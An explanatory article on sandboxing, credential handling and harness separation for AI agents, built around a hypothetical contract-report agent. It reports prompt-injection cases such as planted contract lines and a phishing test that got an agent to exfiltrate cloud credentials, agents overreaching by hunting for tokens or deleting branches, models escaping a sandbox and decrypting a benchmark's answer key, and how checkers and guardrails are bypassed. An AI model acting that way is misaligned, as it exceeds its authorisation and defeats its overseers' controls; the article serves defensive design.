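# Execution-environment controls for AI agents: sandboxes, data access and saved state

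## The parts of an agent system and the threats to it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. A plain chatbot only returns text, but an agent can run commands, edit files and call other programs, then use the results to choose its next action. It may repeat this for hours. The agent works on a computer, and its developer decides which files, passwords, keys and network addresses that computer can access. Those decisions are the execution-environment controls. They are part of computer security, and much of the reasoning behind them is fifty years old.

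In a hypothetical example, a company wants a report on its supplier contracts, and a developer builds an agent to write it. The agent reads the contracts in the company's document store, installs a software package that extracts tables from PDF files, and queries one internal service, which holds the payment records. It writes the report and shows a preview as a web page. A manager takes two days to approve the preview, and then the agent resumes and finishes the job.

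### One turn of an agent

The model in this system only takes in text and produces text. That was all Anthropic offered when it opened its Claude models to developers in 2023. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how each request got one response, and the developer's application determined what happened next. To turn the model into an agent, developers had to build a loop around it.

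The program that runs this loop is the harness. It calls the model, routes the model's requests, asks people for approval where the developer requires it, and tracks the run's progress. The model's commands and code run in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The files and directories visible to the agent inside the sandbox are its workspace. Terms for these parts vary. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, divides the system into harness and "compute", while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "brain" for the model with its harness and "hands" for the sandbox and other tools.

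Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write the loop out as an algorithm of sixteen lines. With a sandbox added, and fitted to the contract report, it goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a list of messages: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from earlier runs, and the user's request.
2. It sends the list to the model, which replies with a tool call. This is the name of a tool plus its arguments, for instance the shell tool and a command that lists the contracts folder.
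3. The harness parses the reply, checks whether the developer's rules allow the call or demand a person's approval, and passes it to the sandbox.
4. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, here some file names or an error message.
5. The harness appends the output to the list and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loop without limits on cost and running time can cycle indefinitely, so production harnesses usually cap these too.

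OpenAI counts each model response as one turn, however much work follows from it in the sandbox. A single tool call can therefore start a script that opens four hundred contracts within one turn. The harness handles the command that starts the script, but the script opens each file without going through the harness. A developer who wants to limit the files a script opens has to build that limit into the environment where the script runs.

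As the loop runs, the harness also records every model call, tool call and result in a session log kept outside the sandbox. The log is append-only, so programs can add entries but not rewrite old ones. It is separate from the list of messages, which can grow too long for the model to take in at once. On a long run, the harness may therefore summarise or drop older messages before the next call, but in Anthropic's design the log keeps the originals.

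### Where the harm comes from

The list of messages contains both trusted text, such as the user's request, and untrusted text, such as the contents of every contract the agent has opened. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing instructions into material the agent will read in the hope that the model follows them. For example, a supplier could hide a line in a contract telling the agent to send the other suppliers' prices to an outside address. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

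An agent can also cause harm without being attacked, by mistaking one thing for another. In one case from the incident log that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The contract agent might overwrite a signed original that it mistook for a working copy.

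An agent can also understand its task but go beyond what anyone authorised to complete it. Another agent in the same log hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Others uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, attempted changes to a production database, and deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Anthropic, writing about its coding agent Claude Code, attributes these last three incidents to overeagerness. The deleted branches look at least as much like an honest mistake, and outside observers often can't easily tell the two apart.

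Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) argues that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have worked out which benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key.

Anthropic's lists include two other causes. One is a user who directs the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness, and the other is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see such misalignment in practice. Neither cause adds much to the design of the environment, because the limits that restrain an overeager agent also restrain an agent in these two cases.

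### What the environment can limit without knowing the intent

Environment controls can limit the damage from injection, error and overreach without any information about why the agent took an action. For example, a password that isn't in the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the agent looked for it because of a planted instruction, a mistake or overreach.

In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher phished a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine setup work. The prompt told Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. The defences built into and around the model look for departures from what the user wants, and they found none because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can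 reliably stop such an attack, through a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. The internal test used only one prompt, so its result isn't a general rate, but the argument doesn't depend on the rate.

Environment controls cannot distinguish good from bad uses of the access an agent legitimately has. The contract agent must be able to write its report, so it can also enter a wrong figure or delete a good draft. Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and calls the theoretical maximum damage the blast radius. Environment controls mainly limit the blast radius, while training, monitoring and human review do most to lower the likelihood of failure.

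### Least privilege and the confinement problem

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, has become the standard advice for agents. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, the designer starts from no access and grants exceptions. A mistake in that scheme tends to refuse something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. For the contract agent, these principles mean access to the contracts but not to the personnel files, even if both are in the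 same store. Companies use agents partly because they cannot write down every step in advance, so developers can only estimate which privileges are necessary.

Two years earlier, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong output is evidence that a program has done its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing to a file the owner can read. Others are devious, such as encoding the data in the bill for the service or varying the load on the machine in a pattern that another program can measure. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but he thought it quite impractical. His more workable rule lets the program call others, provided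 that each one is either trusted or also confined. For hidden channels such as machine load, he allowed that a customer might accept a limit on how much can leak. The contract agent raises the same problem, because it reads confidential documents and must call other systems to do its job.

### Enforced controls and instructions

Suppose the developer wants the contracts left unchanged. She can write "do not modify the contracts" in the agent's instructions, or she can give the sandbox read-only access to them, so that any attempt to write fails. The instruction works only if the model follows it, while read-only access protects the contracts whatever the model does, as long as the sandbox enforces it.

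Pirch and colleagues class the security guidance in an agent's instruction files as suggestion, because only the model interprets it and later text can override it. They recommend that the harness treat the model the way an operating system treats a user, whom an attacker may deceive and whose requests the system must check in any case. In Zhou and colleagues' account, permissions move from the prompt into explicit rules that the harness applies at run time, and an organisation's rules take precedence over a single project's.

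Training and instructions still protect an agent well against a malicious web page it happens to visit, but less well against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests susceptibility to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was around 5–6%.

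Some controls fall between the two categories. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions before they run and can block them. The agent cannot simply ignore a block, as it could an instruction, but the decision to block is still a model's guess. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the checker let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Willison (2026) later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was to become the default on most plans from 14 August, and that Anthropic's Cat Wu told him "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The evaluations to support her claim were still to come. She was answering a question about prompt injection, so even if she is right, the threats of honest error and overreach remain.

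Human approval also misses some harmful actions. Users accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they gave each one.

A control counts as enforced only if the agent cannot change the program that applies it. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the checks on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who subverts that code can bypass the checks. Similarly, if the contract agent can edit the file that lists its permissions, the list is only another instruction to the agent and does not count as an enforced control.

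Enforcement also takes effort. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and a task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. However, Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, since people have less need to watch an agent that can do little damage. Many things a developer wants can't be enforced at all; for example, no file permission can make an agent quote renewal dates accurately.

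### The decisions in the contract example

The developer of the contract agent has to settle the following before its first run.

- Where does the harness run? It could share the sandbox with the code it starts, which is simpler to build, or it could run on a separate machine.
- How strong must the isolation be? Containers and virtual machines offer different degrees of it, at different cost.
- The document store and the payment service both demand proof of identity. How does the agent get through without holding a key that it could leak?
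- Which of the company's documents should appear in the workspace, and can the agent change them or only read them?
- Installing the package means contacting a server outside the company and running code that strangers wrote. Which network addresses should the sandbox be able to contact, and what could the agent do through each of them?
- Who can open the preview, and for how long?
- During the two days of waiting, does the sandbox keep running, or does the harness save its contents and shut it down? A contract may change in the meantime, or the agent may lose its permission to read it.
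- If a supplier later complains that its prices have leaked, which records would let the company establish what the agent read and what it sent?
- If someone has to stop the run halfway, what exactly do they switch off, and which files, processes and access rights remain afterwards?

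## Separating the harness from the sandbox

The contract agent's developer must first decide whether to run the harness inside the sandbox or on a separate machine. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, calls these layouts "agent in sandbox" and "sandbox as tool". Anthropic and OpenAI both now favour keeping the harness outside the sandbox for reliability, speed and security. Separation improves security by keeping the harness's keys and records away from code in the sandbox, but it does little to stop a misled model from misusing the tools that the harness offers it.

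### One tool call in each layout

Suppose the model's reply contains a shell tool call to run `python extract_tables.py contracts/harlow.pdf`, which extracts the price tables from one supplier's contract.

When the harness runs inside the sandbox, one container holds the harness, the script and the contracts. The harness calls the model over the network using an API key (a password for the model provider's service), which must therefore be in the container. It checks the command in the model's reply against its rules, starts the script as another process on the same machine, reads what the script prints, and records the result in a log in the same container. Unless the developer has built a further barrier between the two processes, the script can read the API key and change the log.

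When the harness runs outside the sandbox, the key, the rules and the log are on the company's server. The harness calls the model from there, checks the reply, and sends the command over the network to the sandbox. The sandbox runs the script on a workspace that holds the contracts and little else, and returns the printed text. The script could search every file in the sandbox without finding the key or the log.

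In both cases, the model names a tool and gets text back. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, therefore treats running the whole agent in a sandbox as a matter of deployment rather than a toolkit feature.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs long agent tasks for customers. Its engineers first put everything in one container, and in April 2026 they explained why they had stopped doing so. When a container failed, the session was lost. When a container stopped responding, an engineer had to revive it by hand. The engineer could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, the engineer had to open a shell inside the container. That container often held a customer's data too, so Anthropic says it essentially had no way to debug. Engineers call a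 server like this a pet, because somebody tends it by hand and losing it would do serious harm. They prefer cattle, which are machines that can replace one another.

The old harness was also built on the assumption that whatever the agent worked on was in the container with it. Customers who wanted the agent to use resources in their own private cloud had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

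In the new design the harness, the sandbox and the session log are separate parts, connected by a few calls:

- `execute(name, input)` sends work to a sandbox or another tool. The harness supplies the tool's name and its input, and gets a string back.
- `provision({resources})` sets up a new container from a standard recipe.
- `emitEvent(id, event)` adds an entry to the session log. The harness makes this call throughout the loop.
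- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for an existing session.
- `getSession(id)` fetches that session's log.

Suppose the sandbox crashes after the contract agent has worked through two hundred contracts. The `execute` call fails, and the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, much as it would a script error. If the model retries, `provision` supplies a new container instead of repairing the old one. The recipe restores only the container's starting state, so the tables already extracted survive only if the harness saved them elsewhere.

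If the harness crashes instead, `wake` starts a replacement, which uses `getSession` to read the log and continues from the last recorded event without needing anything from the old harness's memory. However, a harness can crash after the sandbox has run a command but before recording the result, and the log then doesn't show whether the command took effect. Repeating the command is harmless if it extracts a table, but might do harm if it e-mails a supplier.

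Anthropic also wanted to change the harness without touching the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the reset code became useless. If the harness is separate, engineers can remove such code without rebuilding the environment where customers' work runs.

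The new layout also shortened the time to first token, which is the delay between accepting a piece of work and producing the first fragment of a response. Anthropic reports that this delay fell by roughly 60% at the median and over 90% at the 95th percentile, the level that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy in its code before the harness could call the model, even if the session never ran a command. Now the harness calls the model immediately. In Anthropic's June 2026 account, the container starts in parallel, and sessions that use no tools do without one.

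These figures come from the company's own testing. Both of its accounts give only percentages, without the actual times or the share of sessions that never needed a container. The measure also stops at the first token, so some of the delay may only move to a wait before the first command. The separated layout also adds a delay because every command has to cross the network. Chase regards this as the layout's main drawback, especially for agents that run many small commands. The contract agent can avoid most of this delay by opening all four hundred contracts with one script.

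### OpenAI's division of duties

OpenAI added sandboxes to its Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, in the same month. According to its developer guide, the harness runs the agent loop, calls the model, routes tool calls and manages handoffs between agents. It also handles approvals, tracing (a record of the run's steps), recovery and the run state. The sandbox, which OpenAI calls compute, runs the agent's commands, holds its files, installs packages, uses mounted storage, exposes ports and takes snapshots. OpenAI also suggests keeping billing, audit logs and human review on the harness side, outside any single container.

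OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* applies this split to a programming job on two small services. The harness runs as a trusted process on the developer's machine. For each service, it creates a fresh sandbox and copies in the service's code and a set of instructions. The agent tests the code, edits it and tests it again. The harness then collects a report and a patch (a file listing the proposed changes), saves an audit log, deletes the sandbox and moves on to the next service.

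The two companies divide the work in similar places, but they treat the harness differently. Anthropic keeps the session log outside the harness, which makes the harness disposable. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the harness manages the run state, so the developer has to make sure that state survives a crash. In OpenAI's migration example, the trusted process that runs the harness also holds the credentials, whereas in Anthropic's Managed Agents a separate proxy adds them to requests and the harness never receives them. An attacker who took over the harness would therefore gain more in OpenAI's example.

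The developer doesn't have to run the harness herself. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) announces a harness that OpenAI operates. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, the customer can choose to have no execution environment, a sandbox that OpenAI hosts, or a sandbox that the customer provides. With a customer's sandbox, a small program called an executor connects outwards to OpenAI, receives commands and returns results. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar arrangement, in which tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. A company that uses this arrangement for the contract agent keeps the files on its own machines, but any contract text that the agent reads through a tool still leaves those machines.

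### The security argument

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) tells developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and gives this as a reason for separating harness and compute. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Sooner or later, code that an attacker has chosen will run in the sandbox, because the attacker misled the model or tampered with a package.
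2. That code can use whatever is in the sandbox.
3. A harness inside the sandbox brings valuable things with it, such as the model provider's key, other credentials, the approval rules and the log.
4. If the harness is outside, the code can reach it only through the channel that carries commands in and results out.
5. The harness stays trustworthy even when an attacker has written those results.
6. If the attacker misleads the model instead, the harness refuses the harmful calls that follow.

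If all six are true, an attack that takes over the sandbox gets no further.

If an agent reads outside documents or installs packages, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker chooses the code it runs. Anthropic says that in its old container, an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new sessions without the old restrictions. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but decided that this relied on guessing what Claude couldn't do with them, and Claude keeps getting more capable. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined twelve open-source agents for security testing. They found that a compromise could spread to the operator's own machine in ten of them, usually because of weak separation or excessive privileges. Three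 of those ten had no sandbox.

Chase credits another argument for separation to Nuno Campos of Witan Labs. When everything shares one sandbox, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If the agent has a tool for fetching web pages, any code the model writes can fetch web pages too. With the harness outside the sandbox, the developer can give the agent a payment-records tool without giving scripts in the sandbox access to the payment service.

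The two premises about the harness's own behaviour, that it stays trustworthy and that it refuses harmful calls, are weaker than the rest.

### Output that an attacker may have written

The harness has to handle whatever the sandbox returns, including error messages, file names and the finished report. An attacker can craft this output to attack the harness itself. For example, a poorly written harness might insert a file name from the sandbox into a command that it runs on its own machine. Or it might display the preview in the same web page where the manager clicks "approve", so that code in the preview could click for her. An interface that returns only a string gives an attacker fewer ways to do this, but the harness still has to process the string.

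These problems are familiar from web servers, which have handled hostile input for decades, and the same precautions apply here. In OpenAI's production advice for the migration example, the host validates the sandbox's output before showing anything to a user or applying any change. Pirch and colleagues recommend memory-safe programming languages for the parts that parse untrusted input or enforce rules. These languages prevent a common class of bugs, but not prompt injection. A small, carefully written harness that never executes what it receives can probably stay trustworthy in this sense, but adding even one tool that runs the model's code on the harness's machine removes the separation.

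Published designs tend to assume this trustworthiness. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the rest to be safe. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in policy rules, explicitly assumes that the host application and the enforcement mechanism belong to this base. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that checks tool calls as the agent makes them. It leaves most of the harness out of its trusted base, but acknowledges that the checks still depend on the host to intercept calls and deliver genuine approvals. *Agent libOS* (2026) gives a longer list for its own runtime, including the Python interpreter, the operating system and the person who accepts an approval request. The contract agent's developer would need a similar list to know what to keep patched and guarded.

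An attacker can also target the model with a prompt injection instead of attacking the harness. The harness then works as designed but carries out the attacker's tool call. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything executes it. It also places the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, because its definition covers any component whose compromise would undermine security. A developer can therefore guard the weights against tampering and still not rely on what the model writes.

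### Whether the harness refuses harmful calls

A harness blocks only what its rules forbid, and many harnesses have permissive rules. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for a tool in Managed Agents: its calls can run automatically, wait for a person's approval, or go to the server, which decides whether to run each one, deny it or ask for approval. By default, the built-in tools, including the shell, run automatically, while tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services, require approval. Under these defaults, a misled model's shell command runs, and the developer has to rely on the sandbox to limit the damage. This is sensible if the sandbox is tight. The policies don't apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's own application.

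Stricter rules provide limited protection because a script's actions bypass the harness. Of the twelve agents that Pasquini and colleagues studied, seven had guardrails. All of these guardrails failed because they checked the model's requests, while nothing checked the sandbox's actual behaviour.

Some harmful calls also look exactly like legitimate ones. A hidden line in a supplier's contract might tell the model to append other suppliers' prices to a report that this supplier will later receive. The agent would query the payment service and write to the report, both of which its task requires.

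The model may not object either. Pirch and colleagues ran their attacks on four agents with one open-weight model, then repeated them on an agent called IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. All the models carried out most of the attacks without objection, although some needed rewording. The researchers attribute the lack of objection to the agent's standing instructions, which push a model to be helpful and to assume its surroundings are safe.

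This also weakens Campos's argument. Hostile code can't reach a payment tool on the harness's side, but the model can call it, and a misled model will call it for the attacker. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets it to use its own authority for them. Moving the harness out of the sandbox doesn't fix this. The developer has to narrow the tool itself, for instance by having it return only the payment totals for one named supplier instead of accepting arbitrary queries.

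The harness enforces whatever fixed rules the developer writes, so it won't necessarily refuse a harmful call. But the model can't argue it out of those rules. In *AGATE*, for instance, the model can't get an action allowed by saying that it is safe or approved. Untrusted text can still change the model's plan, and *Agent libOS* doesn't claim to prevent this.

### Laptops, wrapped agents and several sandboxes

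A coding agent on a programmer's laptop usually runs its harness and tools in the same place. Mendral, a company whose agent serves many engineers in the same organisation, gives Claude Code on a laptop as an example. This setup may have no container, and the harness has the same access to files as the programmer. Zhou and colleagues contrast agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex, which give each task its own cloud sandbox, with Claude Code, where the user picks a permission mode somewhere between full autonomy and approval of every call. A local agent can also run its commands in a process-level sandbox, which restricts a single program without creating a separate computer. The harness is then outside the sandbox but on the same machine, so the developer has to make sure that sandboxed commands can't edit the harness's settings.

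A remote harness doesn't automatically make a laptop safer. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* allows a laptop to serve as the environment for a harness that OpenAI runs. This separated layout protects the harness well. The agent's code can read the key that connects the laptop to OpenAI, but that key can only connect environments. However, if the executor runs under the programmer's ordinary account with no further restriction, the agent's commands can reach everything she can, including her own files.

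Some systems instead put the whole agent, including its harness, in a sandbox. Nvidia's NemoClaw does this with the open-source agent OpenClaw. It fixes the configuration in the container image so that the agent can't change it, and sends network traffic and model calls through a gateway that blocks unauthorised connections and keeps credentials away from the agent. Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on both plain OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with up to three attempts per attack. All sixteen worked on OpenClaw and eleven worked on NemoClaw. Five of the attacks tested sandboxing. NemoClaw stopped the four that tried to overwrite the agent's core files, collect credentials, read environment variables and change the configuration, but it didn't stop the one that extracted the system prompt.

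Most of the attacks that still worked targeted things inside the wrapper, tampering with the agent's memory and log files and reading other users' data. This is expected, because NemoClaw puts a boundary around the harness and the code but none between them. The wrapper does weaken one argument for separation, since a harness inside a sandbox doesn't have to bring credentials with it if a gateway outside supplies them. Chase reports that two sandbox providers, E2B and Runloop, were working on secret storage for this. The remaining reasons to move the harness out are the log, the approvals and the rules, which matter more for an agent that waits two days for a manager's approval than for one that finishes in five minutes.

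One harness can also control several sandboxes. OpenAI's migration example uses a fresh sandbox for each service, so malicious code in the first service's repository never shares a disk with the second. Anthropic lets one session use many environments, and Claude decides where to send each piece of work. Its engineers at first avoided this because earlier models couldn't manage it. The harness treats each environment as a tool that takes a name and an input and returns a string, so the harness works the same way whether the environment is a container or a phone.

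Text can still travel between sandboxes that share no files. Suppose a developer uses one sandbox to read suppliers' PDFs and another to analyse payment data. If the output of both goes into a single list of messages, an instruction planted in a PDF can lead the model to issue commands in the payment sandbox. OpenAI's example reduces this risk by starting a separate agent run for each service. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs. Sharing a harness also adds a second risk, because anyone who subverts it can send commands to every sandbox it controls.

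### The case for the simpler layout

With Anthropic's original container, the harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. Chase adds that an agent in a sandbox behaves much as it does on the developer's own computer, and that the same command starts it in both places. According to Chase, this layout suits agents that depend closely on particular libraries or on a complicated environment. OpenAI calls the layout convenient for prototypes.

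Separating the harness from the sandbox creates new ways to fail. With a self-hosted environment in the Agents API, the customer has to start the sandbox, reconnect it, shut it down and save any files worth keeping. OpenAI warns that the agent can remain waiting for a result if the program that answers a tool call is unavailable. Much of the security work also remains after separation. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who host their own sandboxes responsible for hardening them and restricting their network access. A small team might do better with one well-restricted container than with a separate harness and a sandbox that has unrestricted network access.

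The simpler layout also has everyday drawbacks. Chase points out that changing the agent means rebuilding the container image, that the agent can't respond until the sandbox is running, and that anyone who breaks in can copy the agent's code and prompts. These drawbacks could be acceptable for a single short run that summarises public filings, especially with a spending limit on the model key.

The contract agent is a poor fit for the simpler layout because it reads documents from outsiders, installs a package written by strangers, queries payment records and waits two days for an approval. Its developer keeps the harness, the approval rules and the session log on the company's own server. She also puts a narrow tool for querying payment records there, and gives the sandbox only the contracts and the programs that read them.

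## How strongly a sandbox isolates code

The contract agent's scripts run on a host computer that probably does other work too. It might run other companies' jobs or hold a programmer's own files. A sandbox is strong if the code inside it can't affect the rest of the host.

How strongly a sandbox isolates code depends mostly on the kernel, the core program of the operating system. An ordinary program can't read a disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to make a request, called a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses. Kernels are large and have bugs, and a program that exploits a bug can get something the kernel should have refused. The main types of sandbox differ in how much of the host's kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

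### Four types of isolation

The lightest type of sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel blocks some of its requests. Anthropic uses this type for Claude Code's shell tool, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can read files, write only inside the workspace and make no network connections, according to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*. The code still shares the host's kernel and can read files unrelated to its task.

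With this type of sandbox, the file rules and the network rules depend on each other. If the network is open, a script can read a password file and send it to an outside server. If the script can write anywhere, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Process restrictions add almost nothing to start-up time because no second system has to boot. They do take effort, because every tool the agent uses has to work within the rules. GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code, runs its agents under Sandbox Runtime (SRT), the open-source version of Anthropic's sandbox. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed opening the standard directory for temporary files, partly because models tend to write there anyway. GitLab's documentation now lists that directory as writable.

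A container gives a group of programs its own view of the machine. Kernel features called namespaces show these programs a separate set of files, processes and network connections, while cgroups cap the memory and processor time they can use. To the contract agent's script, the container looks like a whole computer. But every container on a host sends its system calls to the same kernel. manveerc, in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, considers this shared kernel a liability once an agent can write its own scripts and install packages.

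A container starts quickly once its image (the packaged files it runs from) is on the host, though downloading the image and copying in the workspace can take much longer. Containers are also convenient because the same image runs on a laptop and a server. But a misconfigured container can have direct access to parts of the host.

The University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether models can escape from containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that leading models escaped in scenarios with well-known configuration errors but solved none of the kernel-level scenarios. Every escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a published flaw. The models did better when they could use more tokens, so these March 2026 results probably understate what an attacker with more tokens and a newer model could do.

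A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that intercepts the code's system calls, handles most of them itself, and makes a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. The host's kernel is still shared, but the code can reach less of it. Each interception takes time, so a script that opens thousands of small files slows down more than one that mostly calculates. Some software also needs system calls that the user-space kernel doesn't support.

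A virtual machine has its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features keep this kernel apart from the host's, and a program called the virtual machine monitor imitates hardware such as a disk and a network card. Small versions are called microVMs. Firecracker, for example, keeps the monitor minimal, while Kata lets developers manage a virtual machine with the tools they use for containers. The code and the host still share the physical processor, the monitor, and the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

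A microVM generally takes longer to start than a container because it has to boot its own kernel, and it reserves memory for that kernel. It also needs a host that offers hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud servers don't. The slower start hardly matters for the contract agent, which will wait two days for a manager. It matters more in a chat product, although the developer can hide much of the delay by calling the model while the sandbox starts, as Anthropic does in Managed Agents.

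### The agent-sandbox taxonomy

When people call an agent "sandboxed", they may mean any of these types. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, announced an open scheme for telling them apart, along with scores for 26 products. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1, cooperative: the code can ignore the limit. One example is a setting that asks programs to send their traffic through a proxy, since a program can simply connect directly.
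- 2, software-enforced: a separate program applies the limit and the code can't get around it from inside, but the operator can change it. Ordinary containers get this grade.
- 3, kernel-enforced: the kernel applies a rule that nobody can loosen during the session. A container whose system calls the kernel also filters gets a 3, and so does gVisor.
- 4, structural: the thing to attack isn't in the sandbox at all. A sandbox with no network device scores 4 for its network, and a microVM scores 4 for isolation because the code deals with its own kernel.

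A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely the operator can adjust each layer. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, also has rules to prevent inflated scores. If the code can use an override, the layer scores at most 1. A layer that relies on the isolation boundary can't score higher than the boundary itself, but a log or a store of keys outside the sandbox can. Human approval gets no score because a person, not the sandbox, makes the decision.

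Suppose the contract agent's developer compares two configurations, both with the harness and the session log on the company's server. In the "open microVM", she leaves the network unrestricted and passes in the keys for the document store and the payment service as environment variables. In the "closed container", she has the kernel filter system calls, allows connections only to listed addresses, keeps all keys outside, and puts payment queries behind a tool with fixed rules. Under the scoring guide, the strengths come out roughly as follows:

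| Layer | Open microVM | Closed container |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation (what separates the code from the host) | 4: its own kernel | 3: shared kernel, filtered system calls |
| Resource limits (processor, memory, disk, time) | 4: fixed when the machine starts | 3: caps set in the kernel |
| Filesystem boundary | 4: a separate disk | 3: only the contracts folder is visible |
| Network boundary | 0: any destination | 3: kernel filter with a list of addresses |
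| Credentials | 0: the code can read every key | 4: no key enters the sandbox |
| Action governance (which operations the agent may perform) | None | 2: fixed rules for payment queries |
| Observability and audit | 2: outside log of commands | 2: outside log of commands |

The open microVM gets the top score for the three lowest layers, but a script inside it can read the payment key and send it anywhere in a single request. Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials, and the open microVM falls short on two of them. georgebuilds says this combination is the most common setup and gives a false sense of security. The announcement cites no survey to support the claim that it is the most common, but the weakness doesn't depend on how common the setup is.

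The closed container meets the thresholds for all seven of the taxonomy's threats, which include data theft, damage to files and escape from the sandbox. But it fails the guide's own checklist, which requires a score of 4 for compute isolation whenever an agent runs untrusted code, as the contract agent does when it installs the package. The developer can satisfy both by replacing the container with a microVM and keeping the other controls. When someone combines two products, the taxonomy uses the higher score at each layer, but this makes sense only if both products' controls cover the same code and the same traffic.

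The scores describe the kind of mechanism and give little information about how well someone built it. A network score of 3 doesn't show what the agent could do through the addresses on the list. Graders can also disagree. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder lists namespaces under 3, whereas the guide gives them a 2 unless the kernel also restricts what the code can ask for. He notes that almost all the published product scores come from documentation, without hands-on testing, and that no layer covers what happens after containment fails.

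The taxonomy includes a program that tests a sandbox from the inside. The program can wrongly report no isolation when it runs in some virtual machines, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox.

### Failing open and failing closed

These grades assume that the sandbox has started. When a control breaks, it can fail open, which leaves everything permitted, or fail closed, which stops the work. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed, but many products fail open so that users can keep working.

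GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a sandbox that fails open. GitLab runs each agent task as a job on a machine called a runner. The sandbox starts only if the job's container image includes Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime and the job has permission to create the namespaces it needs. If either condition isn't met, the task runs without the sandbox by default. The administrator's network rules then have no effect, and the agent can contact any address the runner can.

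GitLab prints a warning in the job log. But as GitLab says, "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected," and people have little reason to read the log of a job that finished normally.

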